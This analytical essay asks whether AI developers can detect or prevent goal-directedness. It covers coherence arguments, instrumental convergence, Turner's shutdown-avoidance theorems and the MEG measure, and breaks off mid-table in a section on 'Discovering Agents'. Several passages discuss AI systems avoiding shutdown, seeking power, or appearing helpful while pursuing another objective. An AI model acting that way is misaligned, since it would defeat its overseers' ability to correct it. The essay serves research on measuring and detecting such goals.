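# Why AI developers cannot yet choose whether their systems are goal-directed

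## What it would mean to choose whether a system has goals

In AI research, goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour works towards some outcome and adapts when circumstances change. A chess program that plays to win is fairly goal-directed, at least within the game, while a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit is not goal-directed at all. Many of AI safety researchers' worries begin with this property, because a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal might work against the people who built it. Some of these researchers have suggested building capable systems with no goals of their own. Developers have that option only if they can tell which kind of system they have built and can get the kind they set out to build.

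### Policies, rewards and tests

Developers train a network to produce a modern AI system's behavior, rather than writing out the rules by which it acts. Training produces a *policy*, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. In a small enough world, a policy is a list with one action for each situation, and *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* treats it this way. In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, an action becomes more likely when it is followed by reward, a number from a scoring rule that the developers chose.

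A *utility function* assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A *utility maximiser* always takes the available action with the highest expected utility. It calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adding up the results. Utility is different from reward, which is part of the training process. A network trained with reward may end up with a goal other than reward, or with no goal.

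There are broadly two ways to test whether a system has goals. A *behavioural test* uses only what the system does, and a *mechanistic test* looks at its internal workings. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows why the difference matters in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, with an example of two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations and picks the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically, so no behavioural test under the ordinary rules could tell them apart. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table keeps lining up its noughts and loses to any competent player.

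Shah suggests that to say a system has a goal is to predict what it will do in situations nobody has seen yet. He doesn't think finding a search inside the system settles whether it has one. A program might search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, which hardly counts as a goal, and many people pursue goals without having a goal written into their brains to consult.

Behavioural evidence also gets harder to interpret as systems improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at a task is increasingly weak evidence of what a capable system is pursuing, because a system with the wrong objective may have reason to look helpful.

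### From thermostat to utility maximiser

Goal-directedness comes in degrees. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) illustrates this with a series of thermostats. (X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) The first is an ordinary thermostat, the second has a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, and the third controls the windows intelligently. Further improvements eventually produce a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to hold the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. This system is close to a utility maximiser.

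No physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because maximising utility exactly takes more computation than any real system has. Grace uses "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards particular outcomes without being utility maximisers, and she counts people among them. Less goal-directed still are "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it. Her example is a robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north if it is in the hallway, or raising its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. With enough of these reflexes it might tidy a house quite reliably, but it would not discover a strange new way to tidy. Grace sees no pressure on it to become a more consistent agent, unless one of its reflexes happens to be about changing itself.

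She also doubts that systems can be placed on a single line from thermostat to maximiser, since how consistently a system evaluates its options and how much it tends to modify itself could vary separately. More recent attempts to measure goal-directedness do divide it into parts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a protocol, FIT-Eval, that scores purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence on separate scales. Level 0 for purpose is purely reactive behaviour, and level 4 for volition is self-directed agency that the system sustains across contexts. A developer who wants a system "without goals" therefore has to specify which of these scores must be low and how low they must be.

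### Why every system maximises something

Whether a system maximises some utility function is too simple a test of whether it has goals, though according to one argument any very capable system must maximise one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Holding an apple, they will pay a little each time to swap it for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for the original apple, which leaves them where they started but with less money. According to such *coherence arguments*, anyone who avoids all predictable losses of this kind is maximising expected utility. A superintelligent system would presumably avoid them, so on this argument it would maximise utility and therefore have goals.

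In December 2018 Shah argued that the last step fails, because one can describe any behaviour whatever as maximising something. Take a device with two buttons, Left and Right, that presses one of them in each of three rounds. There are eight possible sequences. This device presses Left, Right, Right, for no better reason than that a worn part inside happens to turn that way. Now write down a utility function that gives one point for each press that matches that list. The device scores three, and each of the other seven sequences scores two or less. The device maximises the function perfectly! The same trick works for a device that presses Right, Left, Left, or for one that follows a table of random numbers. In general, for any policy, let

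U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy gets the maximum score at every step, but we learn nothing about the policy from this, because we had to know it already to write the function.

Adding a lamp to the example shows what a real goal would add. Left switches the lamp on, Right switches it off, and a second device presses Left three times. This record exactly fits both maximising the number of rounds with the lamp lit and maximising the number of Left presses. If somebody then swaps the wires, a device that aimed to keep the lamp lit, and that can notice the change, will start pressing Right. A device that was only pressing Left will keep doing so, even though this now switches the lamp off.

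Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goals but disagrees with Shah about what follows. As AI Impacts sets out her argument, a system that already has something like preferences loses by being inconsistent, much as a company wastes effort when it cycles through three chief executives with different plans. Removing the waste would usually leave the system pursuing roughly the same things more forcefully. This seems right, but it requires a system that can detect its inconsistencies, has enough at stake for them to matter, takes the losses as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. AI Impacts leaves open how strong this pressure toward goal-directed behavior is. The pressure also doesn't apply to a system without preferences, which is the kind our developer wants.

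The ways to make maximisation a usable test all restrict which functions count. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* gives more weight to simple reward functions, so a function that merely lists the behaviour counts for little. Another approach is to name a candidate goal first and then measure how well it accounts for what the system does. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, notes that formal measures of goal-directedness work this way, relative to a candidate utility function or a class of them. With this approach, a low score rules out only the candidates that were tested.

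### Why the choice might matter

A system with a goal has a reason to pursue whatever helps achieve it. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they come into conflict when energy runs short and each needs what the other has. By the same reasoning, a system with almost any goal has some reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that the same intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final ones. *The Veto Variable* calls goal-directedness the "load-bearing property" in its own version of this worry, which requires neither sentience nor malice.

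The scope of the instrumental convergence thesis is contested. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often run together. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, but Thorstad finds that the leading defences of it establish only weaker claims. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too.

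The informal defence is that training will produce badly misaligned systems. Thorstad grants that training can reward the wrong thing, that goals can carry over badly to new situations, and that some of this may escape detection. But he denies that the known cases come close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. Many of them involve very simple systems, like the game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. He thinks language models understand instructions too well for this. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. A cautious reader might not put much weight on that exchange, since it is much better evidence that the model recognises a terrible plan when someone describes one than of what a system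 would do when left to carry out a task.

His criticism of the formal defence is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about idealised agents that move between a finite number of states and collect reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect from there onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. So power is roughly the ability to do well later, whatever turns out to be worth doing. Turner and colleagues showed that if one state offers all the options of another, plus others, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so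 under most shufflings the agent does better by avoiding it.

Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is still far from disempowering humanity. He also proposes an odd fix, which is to replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents should go there. If that conclusion seems silly, because a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting options is not a good guide to what such an agent would do.

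An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most ways of shuffling its values would have favoured staying on. The shuffled values matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the model does not include training.

Developers still have reason to want a choice. Thorstad disputes the catastrophic claim, but a system could be a serious nuisance to its developers, or do a good deal of harm, without causing a catastrophe. He also repeatedly stresses the need for substantive assumptions about what a particular system values and how it came to value it, and somebody has to find those things out.

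### Unwilling or unable

Developers might never choose to build capable systems without goals, because agents sell better. This commercial problem is separate from the technical claim that a developer who wanted such a system, and was ready to give up the sales, could not reliably build one. A law against agents would address the commercial problem but not the technical one. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah expects superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency, but he sees nothing in the nature of intelligence that requires this. He doesn't claim to know how to build the alternative, only that nobody knows enough to rule it out.

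To choose whether a system has goals, a developer would have to do three things. The first is to detect goal-directedness in a trained system, with a test that would also catch goals nobody had in mind. The second is to steer training away from goal-directedness, which is difficult if training can produce goals that nobody asked for, for instance through learned optimisation (a search for good actions that a network acquires although nobody built it in). The third is to prevent goal-directedness from appearing in use, when customers put the system into unfamiliar situations or connect a program that only answers questions to other software that acts on the answers. The second and third depend on detection. Without a working test, for example, a developer who changes the training method cannot tell whether the change had any effect.

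Not everybody thinks the problem is this hard. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), Chiappetta and Mahari argue that developers can adjust how intentional a system's behaviour is by changing its memory, planning and access to tools. A system without memory or tools can't get far with any long project. But these controls limit what a system can do about a goal and leave open whether it has one. Chiappetta and Mahari also leave further validation of their test, FIT-Eval, to future work.

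Grace argued that the forces pushing AI towards goals have some finite strength, which nobody had measured, and that they might be too weak to matter. As part of that argument, she described a world in which it is easy to choose whether a system has goals. In that world, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E (an image generator), which transform an input in some known way without trying to bring anything about. Companies that want to make non-agentic systems can easily do so. No one sees an incoherent system make itself more coherent, and training has never produced an agent unexpectedly.

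Her remark about demand has held up least well. By 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* described AI systems as increasingly at work in autonomous, long-horizon settings. But demand affects which systems developers would choose to build, and is little evidence of whether they can make that choice. The more relevant signs are companies having no trouble making non-agentic systems and training not producing agents unexpectedly. Both are hard to check, because a company would have to be able to recognise a non-agentic system to report that it had no trouble making one, and someone would have to notice if training did produce an unexpected agent.

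Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied with a definition of goal-directedness that doesn't rely on utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it ensures fairly reliably that some objective comes about, and they expect people to build such systems because people have objectives. They think whether a weak pseudo-agent is enough depends on how hard the objective is. One may be enough to drive a car from one place to another. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity as a whole currently cannot achieve has to find new routes, almost by definition, and most new routes will include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They think a system could in principle avoid those steps, but nobody yet knows how to build one that does so for hard enough objectives.

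The word "most" is open to Thorstad's complaint about counting, since we can't infer which route a given system will take from the number of bad routes. Still, the reply weakens the case for the easy world. A reflex robot that tidies houses without having goals is no evidence that a system able to cure an incurable disease could also lack them. Jenner and Treutlein also consider an oracle, a system that only suggests plans for people to carry out, and they count the oracle and the people together as one goal-directed system. On that view, a developer could deliver a system without goals, as promised, and the customer could supply the goal.

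Their definition makes systems harder to test. The lookup table that plays noughts and crosses reliably avoids losing, so by this standard it is as goal-directed as the program that searches, until someone changes the rules.

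## Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a test by prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether something has goals without looking inside it. He described different ways of predicting behaviour. People who take the *physical stance* use the laws of physics and what they know about the thing's construction. People who take the *intentional stance* treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants. In Dennett's view, we may ascribe goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict what it does.

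A falling stone fails this test, because Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

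A useful description of this kind may or may not also be true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that its usefulness is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. A developer can make a lot of progress without settling this question, since she mostly needs to predict what the system will do.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system's moves and compares two explanations of them. One is that the system is a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by some rule. The other is that it is an *agent*, which usually makes the best move towards some goal and occasionally makes a mistake. The observer works out how probable the moves would be under each explanation, averaging over many possible rules and over the possible goals. If the two explanations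 start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanation covered every rule that picks a direction based on the last move and the kind of cell in front, more than 100 trillion rules in all. The agent explanation covered four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows the negative log probability of the moves under each explanation, so a lower number means a better prediction.

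| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed balloons partway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results look sensible. The triangle on the roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the blue balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all counted in favour of the agent explanation.

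The results also depend heavily on what the observer counts as a goal. The figure of 30.3 for the triangle that changed balloons comes from a version of the calculation that lets agents switch goals. Without that allowance, the figure is 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device. The triangle that turned at walls could not be classified as an agent with a goal involving walls, because all four goals were balloons. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

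The last row has a different problem. The calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the random triangle is a device, but both explanations are poor. Giving each of the four directions an equal chance at each of the 100 steps would score 138.6, which is better than either.

### How the measure works

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares explaining a system by a goal with chance, instead of with a rival explanation. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Calculating MEG takes three steps.

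The first step is to pick out the system's decisions and a candidate utility function. In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of a small grid sees a block of cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and then moves left or right. The decision is the direction, and the candidate utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The second step is to work out how something with that utility function would behave. A perfect cheese-seeker would always go to the cheese, but real systems make mistakes, and we don't want to say that only perfect systems have goals. So the measure includes a prediction for every level of success. Many policies can reach the same level, and MacDermott and colleagues take the most random of them, which is the one with the highest *entropy*. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by making all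 its mistakes when the cheese is on the left. Nothing in the utility function gives us a reason to expect that, so the prediction spreads the mistakes evenly. For a single decision, these most-random policies have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | *d′*, *s*]),

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is an action, and the sum runs over all the available actions *d′*. The number β sets how competent the imagined system is. At β = 0 it acts at random, at high values it almost always takes the best action, and at negative values it favours the worst one. For several decisions in a row, the calculation starts from the last decision and works backwards, so that the value of an action includes what it makes possible later.

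The third step is to find the β that best predicts what the system actually does, and to compare its predictions with random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(*d_t* | *s_t*) − log(1/*n_t*) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, *n_t* is the number of actions available at step *t*, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that the actual policy produces. The logarithms are there because the probabilities of successive actions multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. (This version of the formula is for problems in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The general definition takes the maximum over the whole set of most-random policies.)

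### Scoring a mouse

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives log ½, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

Other values of β give lower scores. A prediction that the mouse succeeds 70% of the time beats chance by 0.17, and a prediction of 90% beats it by 0.15. A prediction of 100% scores minus infinity, because it gives the mouse's mistakes a probability of zero and the score uses the logarithm of that probability.

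A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A score of 0.19 means that each move is, on average, about 1.2 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under coin tossing. One such move is weak evidence, but a record of twenty would typically be nearly 50 times as probable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading MEG this way, as an amount of evidence. Larger problems give more opportunity for evidence, so a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 6.9 if it faces ten such choices in a row. A developer therefore can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes.

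A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. Avoiding the cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it every time. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but its MEG score for cheese is 0. It gets the cheese exactly as often as a random mouse does, so no value of β predicts its moves better than chance. A high MEG score therefore requires more than predictability. But if we score the same mouse on which side of the grid it ends up on, it gets the full 0.69. Its score depends entirely on which outcome the evaluator thought to measure.

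### Scale, bounds and intermediate goals

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. The choice of units is arbitrary, so it should not affect the score. It does affect the results of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a related method for inferring goals from behaviour, if one simply plugs a utility function into it. With the cheese at +1 and its absence at −1, that method would predict that the mouse goes to the cheese 88% of the time. With +2 and −2 it would predict 98%, so a mouse that always goes to the cheese would look more goal-directed under the second function, although the preferences are the same. In MEG, doubling the utilities only halves the best β.

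The score is always between 0 and the sum of log *n_t* over all the decisions. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only best one or the only worst one. When many policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because a system is more likely to do so by chance.

A system also scores 0 for anything it can't affect. If the utility function depends only on tomorrow's weather, every policy the mouse could follow gets the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is random guessing, so it can't predict the mouse's actions any better than random guessing does.

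The most interesting result for a developer is a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose a system's decisions affect some later outcome only through certain intermediate things. Then, if we allow any utility function over each, the system's score for the intermediate things is at least as high as its score for the later outcome. The proof gives each intermediate state *s* the average utility of the outcomes *t* that follow from it:

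U_S(*s*) = Σ_t P(*t* | *s*) × U_T(*t*).

Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so we can make every prediction from the intermediate goal that we could make from the later one. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. A developer worried about plans that take years could therefore find evidence of them without waiting years.

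The condition is hard to meet, though, because the intermediate things have to carry all of the system's influence on the later outcome. A program might try to raise a company's share price next year, partly by writing cheerful press releases and partly by persuading an employee to delay a bad report. If the developer looks only at tomorrow's press releases, the theorem doesn't apply, because some of the influence runs through the employee. To be sure it applies, she would have to measure nearly everything the program can affect by tomorrow.

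### When nobody knows the goal

The measure described so far requires someone to name the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues also define a version for cases where people suspect a goal but can't say what it is, such as a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. This version is the highest score across a class of utility functions. In the mouse and cheese example, there are effectively only three to try, since the mouse can prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

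What the utility function may depend on still matters, especially for systems that take instructions. Suppose a robot is told to fetch the red ball half the time and the blue ball the other half, and it always obeys. If the utility function can depend only on the colour of the ball fetched, the robot scores 0, because it brings each colour as often as a random robot would. If the function can also depend on the instruction, the robot scores 0.69.

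In larger problems, a neural network supplies the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. It raises β when the real system gets more utility than the imagined one, and lowers β when the real system gets less. This finds the best β for a given utility function, but training the network may produce a fairly good utility function and miss a better one, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

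A lower bound can help a developer show that a system has a goal, but not that it has none, because a low result may only mean that the search missed the goal.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal square is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

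In the first experiment, the policies picked an action without regard to its value some fraction of the time and took the best action the rest of the time. The table gives some of the scores.

| Fraction of careless moves | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

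Both scores fall towards zero as the moves become more careless, as they should. More surprisingly, the columns differ: at one careless move in ten, the utility function that the network found predicts the policy far better than the reward for which the policy was optimal. A likely reason is that MEG models mistakes as rarer where they lose more utility. These policies are just as careless beside the cliff as anywhere else, so the actual reward predicts their mistakes badly, while the network can find a function under which all the mistakes lose about the same amount. If this is right, a system could pursue a goal quite reliably and still get a low score for it, because its mistakes don't follow the pattern that MEG assumes.

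The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the actual reward drops as the goal gets larger (apart from a small rise at the end), because more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The unknown-utility score stays high because an optimal agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks strongly directed towards those squares, and the network can learn a utility function that rewards only them.

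In the first row, the unknown-utility score should be at least 37.8, since a network of that size should be able to represent the actual reward, but it averaged 34.3. So the search fell short even in a world of forty squares with a single goal square, and it could fall short by much more in a realistic setting.

### What a low score leaves open

Computing the measure requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, to find out what a system with the candidate goal would have done. A record of what the system did is not enough. Running other policies is easy in a grid, but nobody would want to run a series of arbitrary policies on a company's email. The calculation may also become intractable for large problems. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal laptop and call them preliminary.

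The score also depends on the choice of variables, which is a more serious difficulty. If the outcome is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the two-button device was a perfect maximiser of its own button presses. A language model's actions are the text it outputs, and MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring it on that text would not be very insightful. A developer would have to think of some effect of the text, such as whether a reader changes her mind, and score the model on that instead. If the system is pursuing something that nobody thought of, the score can be misleadingly low.

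The score also covers only the situations in which people observed the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may lead them into different situations. MEG also can't distinguish the two noughts-and-crosses programs under the ordinary rules. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour so far, and leave this to future work.

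MEG is therefore much better at finding a goal than at ruling goals out. A high score for a well-chosen outcome is decent evidence that the system is working towards that outcome, at least in the situations tested. To show that a system has no goals, a developer would need low scores for every outcome it might pursue, in every situation it might meet, from a search that never misses a goal, and nobody knows how to do this for a large system.

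### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument uses variations on the mouse example, and they direct several of these at MEG.

In one case, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so random wandering looks the same as optimal cheese-seeking, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives 0 here, because it subtracts what random guessing would achieve. The objection would be a good one against a measure that only compared behaviour with the best strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that since 0 is also the highest score available, all behaviours are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That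 is true only in the sense that they all score 0, which doesn't make any of them goal-directed towards it.

A better objection is that if a hungry mouse searched every corner of the empty grid, most of us would say it was looking for cheese, but its MEG score for getting cheese would still be 0. A developer could miss an AI system's goal in the same way, by testing it in an environment that happens to lack what the system is after.

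They also replace the mouse with a stone, and accept that MEG may already handle this case. A stone has only one available action, so its maximum score is log 1, which is 0. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the answer may depend on whether we say that the mouse affects its utility. Under MEG's definition, the score is 0, because both moves have the same utility and the only prediction is random guessing. The theorem about influence alone would leave some doubt, since one could draw an arrow from the mouse's move to the black hole.

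The objection about granularity is harder to dismiss. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, legal ownership of the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If only one piece of cheese is ever present, several of these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues could fairly answer that they set out to measure how far a system is pursuing some goal, not which one. Richer tests can also separate some of the candidates. If we offer the mouse cheese on one side and a yellow sponge on the other, and it always takes the cheese, then "wants cheese" scores 0.69 and "wants something yellow" scores 0. But the tests will always leave some candidates unseparated, and these may predict different behaviour in a situation the developer cares about.

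The score also depends on how much detail we use to describe the same behavior. The maximum is 0.69 if we record the mouse's decision as left or right, but 2.08 if we record it as one of eight compass directions, only one of which leads to the cheese.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, two mice watch each other and decide where to go. They argue that the causal diagram then contains loops and the calculation becomes intractable. But if the mice move at the same time, each can see only the other's earlier moves, and a diagram with a separate point for each move has no loops. We can also score one mouse without working out the best strategy for both, by treating the other mouse as part of the environment.

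This stops working if the second mouse adapts to the first one's policy, for instance by learning over many runs that the first mouse often bluffs. To calculate MEG, we have to imagine the first mouse following other policies, and the second mouse would have learned something different from each. So the objection holds here, as it does for any AI system that works among people who learn what to expect from it.

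Rajcic and Søgaard are also doubtful about tests that look inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many forms inside a system for a test to recognise. The result is narrow because the classifier was given only raw weights, while a probe normally reads a network's activity as it processes an input.

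They conclude that a measure like MEG describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. I think most of their individual examples fail when checked against MEG's definition, but the general conclusion holds without them.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because once people agree on the environment, the variables and the candidate utility function, the known-utility version always gives the same number, much as a car has a definite speed relative to a chosen reference point. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as one tool among others, provided that users state their assumptions. The danger for a developer lies in those assumptions, because a company that wanted to report that its system has no goals could choose outcomes that the system does not pursue.

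As an alternative, they suggest running many agents together in realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without trying to say what the agents want. They admit that the simulations would have to keep up with changes in how people use AI systems. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as persistence, so the results would still depend partly on the observer's choices.

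### From mice to language models

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, still treated a definition that could measure a system's goals, or its lack of them, as something yet to be found. Work on language models has tended to use other measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a task it has been given.

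The experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* are closer to the example of the mouse and its cheese. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, walk to a goal square in fully visible grids. They measured how often it chose the best available move, and did not calculate MEG. It did so 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. The lower figure could mean that the model pursued the goal less consistently, or only that it found large grids harder. MEG has the same problem, since a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time gets the same score whether it has a poor sense of smell or isn't very interested in cheese.

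The researchers also put a key in some of the grids, with no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Another set of grids had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

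A MEG score for reaching the goal square would not have revealed this attraction to keys. A researcher would have had to suspect that the model was attracted to keys, or run the unknown-utility version on a description of the grid that included them. This is feasible in a grid with few objects, where a researcher can list everything the model might pursue.

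## Testing by changing the consequences of actions

Swapping a lamp's wires is enough to distinguish a device that aims to keep the lamp lit from one that merely presses Left, because only the first would change what it presses. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, built a general test on the same idea. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit it, even if it stops the water as well as a plug, because it would not change size if someone widened the pipe.

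The rock is a problem for tests based only on what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues think the agents-and-devices calculation of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify it as an agent, because it happens to be optimal for blocking the pipe. They also point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a plain description of what it does is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. Changing the consequences avoids both problems, because the rock's behaviour will stay the same, while even a system with a single left-or-right choice can choose differently.

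### Events and the rules behind them

The test uses two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* are the things that happen in a single run, such as which way a mouse turns, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, the rule that produces it from whatever directly affects it. The mechanism behind the mouse's turn is its decision rule, or policy.

A tester can change either kind of variable. If she picks the mouse up in the middle of one run and puts it down on the left, she changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to plan for it. Making the floor more slippery in all later runs changes a mechanism. The mouse can learn about this change over repeated runs, and the tester can then check whether its decision rule is different.

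### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse has to choose before it knows where the cheese is. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

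There are two ways to get the cheese by choosing right. The mouse can arrive on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left. The total probability is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds the other 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The table shows how these figures change when the tester varies *p*, *q* or both, and compares the cheese-seeker with a mouse that goes right out of habit.

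| *p* | *q* | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Cheese-seeker | Creature of habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
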